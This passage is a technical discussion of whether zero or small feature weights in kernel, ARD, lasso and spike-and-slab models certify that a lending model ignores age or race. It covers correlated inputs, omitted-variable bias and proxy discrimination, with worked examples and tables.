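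Cai attributes part of this to how distances behave when there are many inputs. For independent standard normal inputs with equal length-scales, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two applicants is about 100% of the mean with two inputs, but only 22% with 40. If all applicants are about equally far apart, the kernel matrix contains little information about which input makes them differ.

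A rule of this kind labels an input without changing the model. To make the model invariant to age, the lender still has to set the weight on age to exactly zero, refit the rest of the model and deploy the new version.

### Small weights with large effects

A small weight does not even guarantee a small effect. In *Projection Predictive Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, Piironen and Vehtari (2015) simulated a target that was the sum of eight curves, one for each input, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The curves were sections of sine waves, ranging from almost straight to a full cycle. Each contributed a variance of 1, so all eight inputs mattered equally for squared error. They fitted an ARD model to 300 observations, repeated this for 200 data sets, and averaged the inverse length-scales.

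The inputs with nearly straight curves scored far below the strongly curved ones. Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis* and found that ARD gave half of the inputs weights close to zero. Yet the straightest curve raises the target by 3.4 across its input's range, while the most curved one varies by at most 2.8. An auditor who looked only at the weights would therefore worry least about the input with the larger total effect.

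This happens because a length-scale measures the distance over which a function bends, not how much its value changes. Under the squared-exponential kernel, the typical slope along input j is σ_f/ℓⱼ, where σ_f is the signal standard deviation and ℓⱼ is the length-scale. A model can therefore fit a steep straight line with a very long length-scale if σ_f is also large.

The data may also fail to determine the length-scale. Cai describes a theorem that Zhang proved in 2004 for kernels of the Matérn family, which includes the exponential kernel σ_f² exp(−d/ℓ), where d is the distance between two points. If observations become ever denser within a fixed region, the analyst can estimate the ratio σ_f²/ℓ but not the signal variance σ_f² and the length-scale ℓ separately. For example, no amount of data from the region can reliably distinguish a signal variance of 1 and a length-scale of 2 from a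 signal variance of 100 and a length-scale of 200, even though the inverse length-scale is 0.5 in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

The theorem does not cover the squared-exponential kernel, and it concerns denser sampling of a fixed region, which differs from adding more applicants with many characteristics each. It therefore gives reason to suspect the problem in most ARD models but does not prove it. Cai reports the same problem in practice, where two runs can achieve almost the same marginal likelihood and predictions with visibly different length-scales. The ranking of the inputs tends to be more stable than the sizes of their weights.

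Because the marginal likelihood can have several peaks, two analysts may also classify different inputs as irrelevant. This does not affect certification of a particular fitted model, whose weights are fixed, but it matters if the lender retrains the model every month, since age could have a tiny weight in one version and a moderate one in the next.

### What a small weight guarantees

A small weight does give a guarantee when combined with two other numbers. Take two applicants x and x′ who differ only in age, by an amount d, and let ℓ be the length-scale of age. We can bound the difference between their scores in four steps.

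1. Every function f that the kernel can generate has the reproducing property: its value at x equals the inner product of f with the function k(x, ·), which gives the similarity of each point to x.
2. The difference f(x) − f(x′) is therefore the inner product of f with k(x, ·) − k(x′, ·). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most ‖f‖ times the norm of k(x, ·) − k(x′, ·).
3. The square of that norm is k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′). For the squared-exponential kernel this equals 2σ_f²(1 − exp(−d²/(2ℓ²))), because the applicants agree on every other input.
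4. Since 1 − exp(−t) is never more than t, the squared norm is at most σ_f²d²/ℓ².

The result is

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ σ_f d/ℓ

Like the proof for a zero weight, the bound holds for every postcode, whatever the correlation between age and postcode. It limits the effect of age but does not rule it out.

With Cai's length-scale of 140 and a difference of d = 4, the ratio d/ℓ is 0.029, so the prediction can move by at most 0.029 times ‖f‖σ_f. An auditor can calculate ‖f‖ from the fitted model as the square root of cᵀKc. If σ_f also maximises the marginal likelihood, the derivative of the likelihood with respect to σ_f is zero, so cᵀKc = tr(C⁻¹K). This trace is the effective number of parameters, a standard measure of how flexible a fit is. A fit with nine effective parameters, for example, has a norm of 3, so the prediction can move by at most 0.086σ_f, or about 9% of the signal standard deviation.

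Whether 9% is small enough depends on how the lender uses the score. If the score sets an interest rate, the effect on any applicant is limited in proportion to the shift in the score. If the lender rejects everyone below a threshold, a shift of 0.086σ_f could still change the decision for applicants near it, which a weight of exactly zero rules out.

The bound also explains the simulation of Piironen and Vehtari. The almost straight curve moves the target by 3.4 over a range of d = 2. If a model reproduces this curve accurately with a length-scale of 20, the bound requires ‖f‖σ_f to be at least 34, so the norm, the signal standard deviation, or both must be large. A lender who reports only the length-scale omits these two values, which are needed to see the effect.

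For the exponential kernel, the same steps give a larger bound, ‖f‖√(2σ_f²d/ℓ). With ℓ = 140 and d = 4, this is 0.24 times ‖f‖σ_f, about eight times the bound for the squared-exponential kernel, because functions from the exponential kernel can change more abruptly. Apart from the norm, this bound depends on the kernel's parameters only through σ_f²/ℓ, the ratio that Zhang showed the data can determine.

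The guarantee covers only the part of the prediction that comes from the kernel. Some Gaussian process models also have a linear term, and if that term includes age, the auditor has to add the absolute value of age's coefficient, times d, to the bound.

### Priors that put probability on zero

A spike-and-slab prior allows weights to be exactly zero. Each input has an indicator γⱼ. If γⱼ = 0, the input's weight is exactly zero (the spike), and if γⱼ = 1, the weight comes from a broad distribution (the slab). The posterior inclusion probability is the probability that γⱼ = 1 given the data. It has a clear meaning, unlike an arbitrary cutoff on the weights, but a yes-or-no answer still requires a threshold, commonly one half.

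Inclusion indicators also have stronger theoretical support than ordinary ARD. Cai reports that Jiang and Tokdar proved in 2021 that a Gaussian process model with these indicators selects exactly the right inputs with probability tending to 1 as the data grow. No such theorem exists for ARD with a cutoff. But Jiang and Tokdar's main results assume independent, normally distributed inputs, so they do not cover a lender's model in which age and postcode are correlated.

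The main drawback is computation time, because d inputs allow 2ᵈ combinations of indicators. An earlier sampling method took nearly three hours on a problem with 100 observations and 1,000 inputs. Dance and Paige's method selected inputs about as well on the same problem in under half a minute. It is faster because it approximates the distribution of the weights and replaces the exact spike with a narrow normal distribution around zero.

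With that replacement, an input can be "excluded" without its inverse length-scale being exactly zero. In their main setting, the spike has a standard deviation of 0.01, so an excluded input can easily have an inverse length-scale of 0.01, slightly larger than the weight of 0.007 that ARD gave Cai's inert input.

The width of the spike also strongly affects the inclusion probabilities. Dance and Paige simulated 300 observations of 100 inputs, five of which mattered, and varied the width.

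| Standard deviation of the spike | Average inclusion probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.003 | 0.34 |
| 0.001 | 1 |

The correct average is 0.05. The model excludes every input at one end of the table and includes them all at the other, although the data are the same. Dance and Paige therefore fit models with 11 widths and average them, giving more weight to models that better predict left-out observations. In this simulation, the averaged model selected inputs almost perfectly and had a prediction error of 0.064, compared with 0.096 for ordinary ARD.

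Their faster version does produce exact zeros, because during training it permanently sets an input's weight to zero once that input's inclusion probability falls to one half or below. If a lender deploys the best of the 11 models and that model has dropped age, its predictions are exactly invariant to age. If the lender deploys the average, an auditor has to check that every model with a positive share in the average has dropped age.

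The same caution applies to a spike at exactly zero. Full Bayesian predictions average over models with and without age. Suppose age has an inclusion probability of 3%, and a given change in age moves the score by 0.5 in the models that include it. That change then moves the averaged score by 0.015. The averaged model still depends on age, even though 97% of the probability is on a weight of exactly zero.

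## How correlated inputs decide which weight becomes zero

When two inputs carry almost the same information, a model can predict well with either, and a sparse method may give one of them zero weight. If the inputs are exact copies, the training data cannot determine which one should get zero weight. If they are near copies, the data can determine this in principle, but often only with many more observations than the analyst has.

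### Exact copies

Suppose age and the postcode index are equal for every applicant in the training data, so x₁ = x₂. Then the objective in each method described so far depends on the two weights only through a sum.

| Method | Effect of setting x₁ = x₂ | What the objective depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Linear ARD | v₁φ₁φ₁ᵀ + v₂φ₂φ₂ᵀ = (v₁ + v₂)φ₁φ₁ᵀ | v₁ + v₂ |
| Gaussian process ARD | (x₁ − x₁′)²/ℓ₁² + (x₂ − x₂′)²/ℓ₂² = (x₁ − x₁′)²(1/ℓ₁² + 1/ℓ₂²) | 1/ℓ₁² + 1/ℓ₂² |
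| Multiple kernel learning | η₁k₁ + η₂k₂ = (η₁ + η₂)k₁ | η₁ + η₂ |

The model of Ruan and colleagues behaves the same way. Its objective depends on β₁² + β₂² with a Gaussian kernel and on |β₁| + |β₂| with a Laplace kernel.

If the best total is 4, then the weights (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) give the same predictions for every applicant in the data, so they fit equally well. Their predictions differ only for applicants whose age and postcode index disagree. An auditor could correctly certify the model with weights (0, 4) as invariant to age and the model with weights (4, 0) as invariant to postcode. Neither zero is the right one, because no minimal sufficient feature set exists for copies, so the recovery theorems do not apply.

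Something other than the data therefore breaks the tie, and in linear ARD with one-at-a-time updates it is the column order. Suppose the algorithm first sets v₁ to its best value, (q² − s)/s². Including x₁ divides both the quality factor and the sparsity factor of x₂ by 1 + v₁s, which equals q²/s. The two factors become s/q and s²/q², so the squared quality factor equals the sparsity factor and the rule sets v₂ to zero. If the algorithm had visited x₂ first, it would have set v₁ to zero.

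In Gaussian process ARD, when two inputs are copies of each other, the starting length-scales decide which one looks less relevant. If the optimiser follows the gradient in the log length-scales in very small steps, ℓ₁² − ℓ₂² stays constant. Suppose the length-scales start at 1 and 3, and the best fit has 1/ℓ₁² + 1/ℓ₂² = 4. They then end at about 0.51 and 2.87. The inverse length-scales are 1.97 and 0.35, so the ratio between them has grown from 3 to nearly 6. Swapping the starting values swaps the result. If both length-scales start at the same value, as they do under the median-distance rule that Cai recommends, they stay equal and neither input looks irrelevant.

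The penalty can also determine whether any weight becomes zero. Multiple kernel learning with p above 1 gives copies equal weights, because equal weights have the largest sum that the constraint allows. The bridge penalty of Cao and colleagues rises steeply near zero and then flattens, so it is smaller when one copy has all the weight than when the copies share it. Such a method produces an exact zero even though the choice between the copies is arbitrary.

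### Near copies

Now suppose the correlation ρ is slightly below 1 and repayment depends only on age, so Y = x₁ + noise, with a noise variance of 1. The numerical examples from here on are original calculations, not published results.

A model that uses only postcode predicts ρx₂. Its error variance is the noise variance plus the part of age that postcode misses, 1 + (1 − ρ²) = 2 − ρ². A model that uses only age has an error variance of 1. With n applicants, the expected difference between their log-likelihoods is therefore about

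(n/2) log(2 − ρ²)

The two models are equally complex, so their log marginal likelihoods differ by about the same amount. At ρ = 0.99, the gap is about 0.5 with 50 applicants, which makes the data only 1.6 times as probable under the correct model. With 1,000 applicants, the gap is about 10, which makes the data about 20,000 times as probable.

These are averages, and in some samples postcode fits better than age. If the effect of age is b instead of 1, this happens with probability of about

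Φ(−b√(n(1 − ρ)/2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. For b = 1 and ρ = 0.99, the probability is 31% with 50 applicants and 1.3% with 1,000. A method that keeps only the better-fitting input would keep different inputs in two independent samples of 50 about 43% of the time.

Repayment is hard to predict, so an effect of 0.2 is more realistic than an effect of 1. The table shows how often the wrong input fits better at that effect size.

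| Correlation | 1,000 applicants | 50,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8% | almost never |
| 0.99 | 33% | 0.1% |
| 0.999 | 44% | 16% |

### How often a relevant input gets zero weight

A method need not choose between the two inputs. Linear ARD can keep both, and it decides on each one given the other. Suppose that postcode is already in the model with a well-determined coefficient, and that age has an effect of 0.2 beyond what postcode explains. The z statistic for age is then centred on

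0.2√(n(1 − ρ²))

instead of 0.2√n, because only the part of age that postcode does not predict can provide evidence about its effect. ARD gives age zero weight when z lies between −1 and 1.

| Correlation | Zero weight with n = 100 | Zero weight with n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | almost never |
| 0.5 | 23% | almost never |
| 0.9 | 52% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 59% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 66% | 51% |

Under the same rule, a useless input gets zero weight 68% of the time, whatever the correlation. At ρ = 0.99 with 100 applicants, ARD therefore gives zero weight to an input with a real effect almost as often as to a useless one. At ρ = 0.95, the lender needs about 1,030 applicants to bring the rate for an input with a real effect down to 16%, which is the rate when the inputs are uncorrelated and there are 100 applicants.

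Even an input with a strong effect can get a zero weight this way. In the earlier example, age has an effect of 1 and postcode has none, with 50 applicants and ρ = 0.99. If the algorithm starts from a model that contains only postcode, it leaves out age about 48% of the time, and the lender would then report a zero weight for the only input that has an effect.

### The irrepresentable condition

Statisticians have worked out when the lasso, and multiple kernel learning, which extends it, set the right weights to zero as the amount of data grows. Zhao and Yu named the requirement the irrepresentable condition in 2006. According to *On Consistency of Signature Using Lasso* (2023), the condition means that the relevant inputs cannot adequately represent the irrelevant ones, and it is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to identify correctly whether each coefficient is positive, negative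 or zero.

Regressing an irrelevant input on all the relevant inputs gives one coefficient for each relevant input. The condition requires these coefficients to add up to a number between −1 and 1, after reversing the sign of each one whose input has a negative effect on Y.

With one relevant input and one irrelevant one, the total is their correlation ρ, so the condition holds for any correlation below 1. With two relevant inputs, it can fail. Suppose repayment rises equally with postcode and income, which are uncorrelated, so that Y = x₂ + x₃ + noise. Age has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.6 with each. The total for age is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is above 1, so the condition fails.

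The lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. With unlimited data it gives these results:

| Penalty λ | Age | Postcode | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty shrinks the coefficients on postcode and income, which leaves part of their effects unexplained. Age is correlated with both unexplained parts, so giving it some weight reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. At λ = 0.9, postcode and income have zero weight and only age, the irrelevant input, remains, because it summarises both of them in a single coefficient. No positive penalty gives the correct pattern of zeros. If higher income lowered repayment instead, the total would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the lasso would correctly drop age. Whether the zeros are right therefore depends on the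 signs of the effects as well as the correlations between inputs.

*The sparsity and bias of the Lasso selection in high-dimensional linear regression* (2008) reports that, for a fixed number of inputs, the condition is necessary for the lasso's zeros to match the true ones, and calls it somewhat restrictive. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) points out that highly correlated inputs can easily violate it.

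Satisfying the condition may not help much in practice. *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* (2016) warns that the margin by which it holds can be very close to zero, which makes it hard to both select the right inputs and estimate their effects well. With a single relevant input, the margin is 1 − ρ. Suppose postcode is that input, with 1,000 applicants, a noise variance of 1 and λ = 0.1. The lasso then gives age, which is irrelevant, a nonzero coefficient about 0.2% of the time when the inputs are uncorrelated, 23% of the time at ρ = 0.9 and 41% of the time at ρ = 0.99.

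These failures mostly add useless inputs. *Least angle and ℓ₁ penalized regression* (2008) concludes from several studies that, with a suitable sequence of penalties, the lasso's models contain all the relevant inputs with high probability, along with some useless ones. This often requires much weaker assumptions than finding exactly the right set. It is also the more useful guarantee for interpreting a zero, because it means that few relevant inputs get zeros. But it holds only for large samples, and the table shows how a heavy penalty can make the lasso drop relevant inputs instead.

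In *Consistency of the group Lasso and multiple kernel learning*, Francis Bach extends the condition to groups of inputs and then to kernels. For groups, he replaces each sign with the group's vector of coefficients divided by the vector's length. The result is slightly weaker than for the lasso. If the total is strictly below 1 for every irrelevant group, the method recovers the right groups, as long as the penalty shrinks towards zero more slowly than 1/√n. If the total exceeds 1 for any irrelevant group, no sequence of penalties recovers both the right groups and the right coefficients. If the largest total is exactly 1, either outcome is possible.

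Bach defines the group lasso's target as the set of groups with nonzero coefficients in the best linear predictor, without assuming that the true relationship is linear. If repayment has a purely U-shaped relation to age, age's coefficient in that predictor can be zero, and a method that recovers the target exactly will then drop age even though it is relevant. Kernels that can represent curves avoid this problem.

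Bach also observes that a much simpler method, ordinary least squares followed by a suitable cutoff, needs no such condition. With unlimited data, it finds the right inputs whenever the covariance matrix is invertible, which for two inputs means any ρ strictly between −1 and 1. The right inputs can therefore be found despite correlation, and the lasso fails because it shrinks the relevant coefficients while it selects.

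Adaptive versions of the lasso and of multiple kernel learning use this by penalising some inputs more than others. In the example with income, suppose an unpenalised first fit gives coefficients of 0.05 on age and 1 on each of the other inputs. If the analyst makes each penalty inversely proportional to the first estimate, age's penalty is 20 times the others', and age's total falls from 1.2 to 0.06. However, the first fit must be accurate enough to distinguish the inputs, which takes more data when they are highly correlated.

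### Guarantees for kernel models

The strongest selection theorem for Gaussian processes applies to models with inclusion indicators and does not cover correlated inputs. Jiang and Tokdar (2019) prove it in *Variable Selection Consistency of Gaussian Process Regression* (published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2021) for a model in which all included inputs share one scale, whereas ARD learns a separate length-scale for each input.

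The proof deals separately with sets that miss a relevant input and sets that include all the relevant inputs plus at least one useless one, and independence matters in both cases.

Correlation lets a model that omits a relevant input get closer to the true function. Suppose the true function is x₁ and the model uses only x₂. If the inputs are independent, the mean squared distance between the model and the true function is at least 1, however flexible the model is. If the inputs have correlation ρ, the function ρx₂ reduces this distance to 1 − ρ², which is about 0.02 at ρ = 0.99. The distance is still positive, but detecting it takes more data.

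A model that uses an extra input can still represent the true function, so Jiang and Tokdar rely on showing that it learns more slowly. With n observations, the best achievable error shrinks like n^(−2/5) for a function of one input with two derivatives, and like n^(−1/3) for such a function of two inputs. The argument requires the true function to have limited smoothness, because the rates would otherwise be too similar. It also requires precise bounds on the prior probability near the true function, which Jiang and Tokdar can calculate because the squared-exponential kernel has an exact expansion when the inputs are independent and normal with equal variances.

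They call this assumption a technical convenience and quite restrictive. They suggest relaxing it to require only that the ratio between the true density of the inputs and an independent normal density stay between two positive constants. Correlated normal inputs do not meet this condition, because for any nonzero ρ the ratio tends to zero in some directions and to infinity in others. The relaxation therefore does not cover a lender's inputs even at ρ = 0.1.

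Chen and colleagues allow correlated normal inputs in their model f(Ux), which learns a whole matrix U. If the inputs x are jointly normal with any invertible covariance matrix, some invertible matrix A makes the coordinates of x′ = Ax independent. Since f(Ux) = f(UA⁻¹x′), each matrix U corresponds to a matrix UA⁻¹ in the new coordinates, with the same predictions and the same penalty. The theorem for independent inputs, including its guarantee about the rank of U, therefore also applies to these correlated inputs.

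They also repeated their simulation with correlated inputs, where neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.5 and more distant ones had progressively less. For each of the four targets, the rank was at most the correct one in a large share of the trials.

The guarantee still applies to a subspace, not to individual inputs, so it cannot show that a fitted model ignores age. The change of coordinates also fails for a model with a separate weight for each input, because UA⁻¹ is generally not diagonal even if U is.

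A variant of the proof by Ruan and colleagues still works for a lender's model with only two inputs, age (x₁) and postcode (x₂). Suppose only postcode is relevant and the inputs are jointly normal. Then x₁ = ρx₂ + a, where the remainder a is independent of postcode.

1. Freeze the leftover a at a fixed value, instead of freezing age itself. The model becomes a function of postcode alone, which enters as both β₁ρx₂ and β₂x₂.
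2. With a Gaussian kernel, this is equivalent to a single weight of √(β₂² + ρ²β₁²) on postcode and zero weight on age.
3. Because a is independent of postcode, the average error of the frozen models equals the error of the original model. The original model therefore cannot have a lower penalised error than the model with zero weight on age.

As in the independent case (ρ = 0), the two can be equal only if the model predicts nothing, so the best weight on age is also exactly zero at ρ = 0.99.

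With two relevant inputs, the argument fails and its conclusion can be false. Let Y = x₂ + x₃ + noise again, with a noise variance of 1, and let age be 0.7x₂ + 0.7x₃ plus a small independent part that brings its variance to 1. A model that predicts zero for everyone has J = 3. Let B be the expectation of YY′k(X, X′) over two independent applicants. The best function for given weights lowers J by at least B/(λ + 1) and at most B/λ; the upper limit comes from a proof by Ruan and colleagues. With a Gaussian kernel, B is at most 0.25 whenever age has zero weight, but can reach 0.377 when only age has weight. At λ = 3, a model without age therefore lowers J by at most 0.083, while a model with only age can lower it by at least 0.094. The best weights therefore include a positive weight for age, although age is predictively irrelevant.

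The theorem that useless inputs get zero weight for every positive λ therefore fails for some correlated inputs. As with the lasso, this happens because age already combines the two inputs that matter. A penalty of 3 is heavy for a target with a variance of 3, and the example doesn't show what happens at the small penalties that analysts normally use.

Correlation also makes it easier for an optimiser to stop where a relevant input has zero weight. Li and Ruan split the slope of the objective, at a point where some inputs have zero weight, into parts with different causes. One is a self-penalising push towards zero, and another pushes the weights up when an excluded input has a linear effect on what the included inputs leave unexplained. If the upward push is weak, the model suppresses the information in the excluded input.

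Suppose that age has a linear effect beyond postcode and that the inputs are jointly normal. For a given fit to postcode, the push is proportional to 1 − ρ² and the pull to (1 − ρ²)². At ρ = 0.95, the push is about 10% of its value for uncorrelated inputs, and the pull is about 1%. There is also a cross term, which can act in either direction, depending on what the penalty prevents the model from learning about postcode. Unless the cross term compensates, the optimiser may leave age's weight at zero even if it would have found the effect with uncorrelated inputs.

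### Refitting, full posteriors and knockoffs

Refitting a model on different samples shows how arbitrary its zeros are. In *Investigating the influence of feature correlations on automatic relevance determination* (2008), Fu and Browne found that combining the relevances from an ensemble of neural networks with ARD separates relevant inputs from irrelevant and redundant ones, but does not rank the relevant inputs reliably. Highly correlated redundant inputs shifted the ranks of relevant inputs by an amount that depended on the strength of the correlation. This supports grouping inputs by relevance more than drawing conclusions about any one input. The experiment concerned ranks, so it does not show how often an exact zero would move from one input to another.

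Stability selection refits the model to many random halves of the data and keeps the inputs selected in, say, at least 75% of the fits. This guards against useless inputs that enter by chance, but it handles near copies badly. Suppose again that only age matters, with an effect of 0.2, and that age and postcode have a correlation of 0.99 across 1,000 applicants. If each fit keeps one of the two inputs, it keeps age about 62% of the time and postcode about 38%, averaged over data sets. Neither average reaches 75%, so the analyst would often discard both inputs, although every fit used one of them. The analyst can avoid this mistake by counting how often a fit keeps at least one of the two, but the result then applies only to the pair as a whole.

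When two inputs are exact copies, an arbitrary choice between them can look perfectly stable. An algorithm that always visits the columns in the same order sets the same copy's weight to zero in every half-sample, so the selection frequencies are 100% and 0%. To reveal that the choice is arbitrary, the analyst has to shuffle the columns or vary the starting values, as well as resampling the data.

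A full posterior distribution represents the ambiguity more directly. When inputs are exact copies, the likelihood depends only on the sum of their weights, so the posterior for how they split that sum reflects only the prior. With inclusion indicators and a prior that favours small models, each of two copies has an inclusion probability of about one half, while the probability that at least one belongs in the model can be close to 1. With three copies, each copy's inclusion probability is about one third, so the common rule of keeping inputs with a probability above one half drops all three.

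When two inputs are near copies, the posterior shifts towards the one that fits better as evidence accumulates. If their log-likelihoods differ by 0.5, their posterior probabilities are about 62% and 38%, which fairly reflects how weak the evidence is. In the single best model, however, one input would be relevant and the other would have zero weight.

Computing such a posterior can be difficult because a prior that strongly favours zeros creates one peak where age has all the weight and another where postcode does. A sampler that starts near one peak may never reach the other, in which case its result looks certain but depends on where it started. Running several samplers from different starting points can expose this. Averaging over both peaks also produces predictions that are not invariant to age, because some of the averaged models use it.

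Knockoffs are artificial inputs that preserve the correlations among the real inputs but have no link to the outcome once the real inputs are known. As Cai explains, comparing each input with its knockoff limits the expected share of useless inputs among those selected. It does not limit how many relevant inputs the method leaves out. If age is one of two normal inputs with a correlation of 0.99, any valid knockoff of age must have a correlation of at least 0.96 with age. Age can then hardly outperform its knockoff, so the method will often leave it out even if it matters.

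### From a zero weight to predictive irrelevance

A zero weight is stronger evidence that an input is irrelevant when relevant inputs rarely get one. Under the linear ARD rule, an irrelevant input gets zero weight 68% of the time. With 1,000 applicants, an input that has an effect of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.9 with an input already in the model gets zero weight 4% of the time. A zero therefore multiplies the odds that the input is irrelevant, rather than having this effect, by about 17. The factor falls to 1.3 at a correlation of 0.99, and to 1.03 if there are also only 100 applicants. In that last case, someone who initially thought age equally likely to have this effect or none would raise the probability that it is irrelevant from 50% to 51% after seeing the zero.

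A lender can be more precise by reporting the range of effects consistent with the data. In the linear model, a zero weight means that the unpenalised estimate of age's effect is within one standard error of zero. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of that estimate, so a zero weight rules out only effects larger than about three standard errors. With a noise variance of 1, the standard error is 1/√(n(1 − ρ²)). At ρ = 0.95, a zero weight from 400 applicants therefore rules out only effects above about 0.47, which would be large for a standardised input. With 50,000 applicants, the limit falls to about 0.04. The lender with 50,000 applicants can reasonably say that age adds little to the prediction of repayment once postcode is known, but the lender with 400 can say only that the model does not use age.

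## Why a model can drop an input and still use what it measures

When age is correlated with postcode, fitting a model without age moves part of age's effect onto postcode, so the scores can still carry much of the same information. Premise 3, which says that a model whose output is invariant to age does not rely on what age measures, therefore does not always hold.

### Where the effect of a dropped input goes

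Suppose that repayment is Y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + noise, and that age (x₁) and the postcode index (x₂) have a correlation of 0.8. Then x₁ = 0.8x₂ + e, where the remainder e is independent of postcode and has a variance of 0.36. Substituting this into the formula for repayment gives

Y = 0.9x₂ + 0.5e + noise

A model without age cannot predict e, so its best weight on postcode is 0.9 instead of 0.5. Statisticians call the extra 0.4 omitted-variable bias. In general, dropping age changes the best weight on postcode from a₂ to a₂ + ρa₁. If older applicants repaid worse, with a₁ = −0.5, dropping age would lower the weight from 0.5 to 0.1. The same shift occurs in a kernel model, because when the weight on age is zero, the model fits the average repayment at each postcode, which is 0.9x₂.

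The table compares the full model with two models that have zero weight on age. In the bottom row, the lender deletes the age term and leaves the postcode weight unchanged.

| Model | Average score of applicants one standard deviation older than average | Mean squared error beyond the noise |
|---|---|---|
| f = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.90 | 0 |
| f = 0.9x₂ | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| f = 0.5x₂ | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Refitting without age removes only a fifth of the difference in average scores. The proof of invariance applies to both models without age, so an auditor who sees only that age has zero weight cannot tell how much of age's effect the weight on postcode includes.

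The shift can even give weight to an input that had no effect before. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, imagine clerks who set interest rates by salary and race and ignore the applicant's neighbourhood:

rate = base − salary − race

Race has a positive code for White applicants. It is uncorrelated with salary but has a correlation of r with the wealth of the neighbourhood. An analyst who fits a model to these decisions without the race column gets

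rate = base − salary − r × neighbourhood

The clerks' discrimination by race becomes discrimination by neighbourhood in the model, and it is stronger when race and neighbourhood are more correlated. Grabowicz and colleagues call this induced discrimination. To avoid it, they fit the model with race included and then average its predictions over the population's distribution of race. In the lender's example, this gives f = 0.5x₂, the bottom row of the table.

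They also simulated yes-or-no outcomes that depended on two ordinary inputs and on group membership. When they dropped group membership, the input correlated with group membership gained influence as that correlation rose. Their averaging method kept that input's influence steady and left a smaller difference in acceptance rates between the groups. In another simulation, the outcome depended on a single input whose correlation with group membership was 0.5. Methods that had to equalise acceptance rates gave more weight to a useless input as its correlation with group membership rose, because they could use it to offset the useful one.

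Adding the sensitive input back reverses the shift. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) describes a bank that predicts default from changes of surname and the number of joint bank accounts. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both inputs lose all their predictive power, because they predicted default only through divorce. A lender that holds data on the sensitive input can run the same check. In the example above, the weight on postcode falls from 0.9 to 0.5 when age returns, so about 44% of the original weight stood for age. The check needs a lot of data when the correlation is high.

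A zero weight on the sensitive input is part of some definitions of proxy discrimination. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, breaks these definitions into elements, including that the model does not use the sensitive attribute and that leaving it out causes the model to use a proxy instead. A lender who reports a zero weight on race has therefore ruled out the direct use of race, but has also confirmed one element of the typical case of proxy discrimination.

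### How much the score reveals

Suppose applicants belong to two groups of equal size, coded as 1 and −1, and the standardised score has a correlation of 0.8 with group. Within each group, the scores are normal with a mean of 0.8 or −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Guessing an applicant's group from the sign of the score is correct with probability Φ(0.8/0.6), or about 91%, compared with 50% without the score.

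| Correlation between score and group | How often the sign identifies the group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 0.8 | 91% |
| 0.95 | 99.9% |

A continuous attribute gives a lower figure for the same correlation. If the score has a correlation of 0.8 with age and both are normal, the score's sign shows whether an applicant is older or younger than average about 80% of the time, partly because many applicants are close to the average age.

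Multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change what someone can infer from the scores. Age can therefore be inferred equally well from the models f = 0.9x₂ and f = 0.5x₂, although the difference in average scores between older and younger applicants is almost twice as large under the first. An auditor concerned about privacy would look at the correlation between score and age, while an applicant who pays a higher interest rate would care more about the size of the difference.

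Several weak proxies can combine into a strong one. Suppose ten inputs each have a correlation of 0.4 with age and are otherwise unrelated to each other. Each input predicts age poorly on its own, but their sum has a correlation of 0.81 with age. If age affects repayment and the model cannot use age directly, fitting the model pushes the weights towards that sum.

Tschantz distinguishes intervening on an input from conditioning on it, which makes the ambiguity in premise 3 precise. Under the model f = 0.9x₂, suppose the lender overwrites every applicant's age with a value one standard deviation above average. The average score stays at 0. If the lender instead selects the applicants who really are that old, their average score is 0.72. A zero weight on age guarantees that overwriting age won't change the scores, but it doesn't determine whether average scores differ between real age groups.

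### Proxy use

Neither comparison shows whether a model infers age at some step and then acts on it. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines this behavior as proxy use. It treats the model as a program and splits it into an intermediate calculation and the rest. The program has proxy use of an attribute if the result of some intermediate calculation meets two conditions.

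1. It is strongly associated with the attribute. The measure of association runs from 0 for independence to 1 for a perfect proxy, and it is high only if each can predict the other.
2. It influences the output. The measure of influence is the probability that the decision changes when the result for one person is replaced by the result for another person chosen at random.

In one of their examples, a bank lends to people in mostly White zip codes. To hide this, it also offers loans to other people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline. Race and loan offers can then be unrelated overall, so an audit of outcomes finds nothing, but the program still contains a step that sorts people by race and acts on the result. In another example, the bank picks one mostly White and one mostly Black zip code. Zip code still predicts race, but being in one of the chosen areas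 does not, so there is no proxy use.

Under this definition, adding an input that has no effect on the output cannot change whether a program has proxy use. Datta and colleagues call this the dummy property. A zero weight on race is therefore no evidence against proxy use of race, because the result depends entirely on the other inputs. They also prove that no definition based only on how outputs depend on inputs can satisfy this property together with three other natural ones, so their definition depends on how the program is written. Two programs that compute the same function can therefore differ in whether they have proxy use, but they cannot differ in output invariance.

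They began their audits by removing the sensitive attribute. Using data on about 48,000 people, they trained a decision tree to predict high income without gender, as a bank might for loan decisions. The tree split first on relationship status, which often reveals gender because its values include "husband" and "wife". Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, studied the same data with a different method and found that being a husband contributed most to gender bias.

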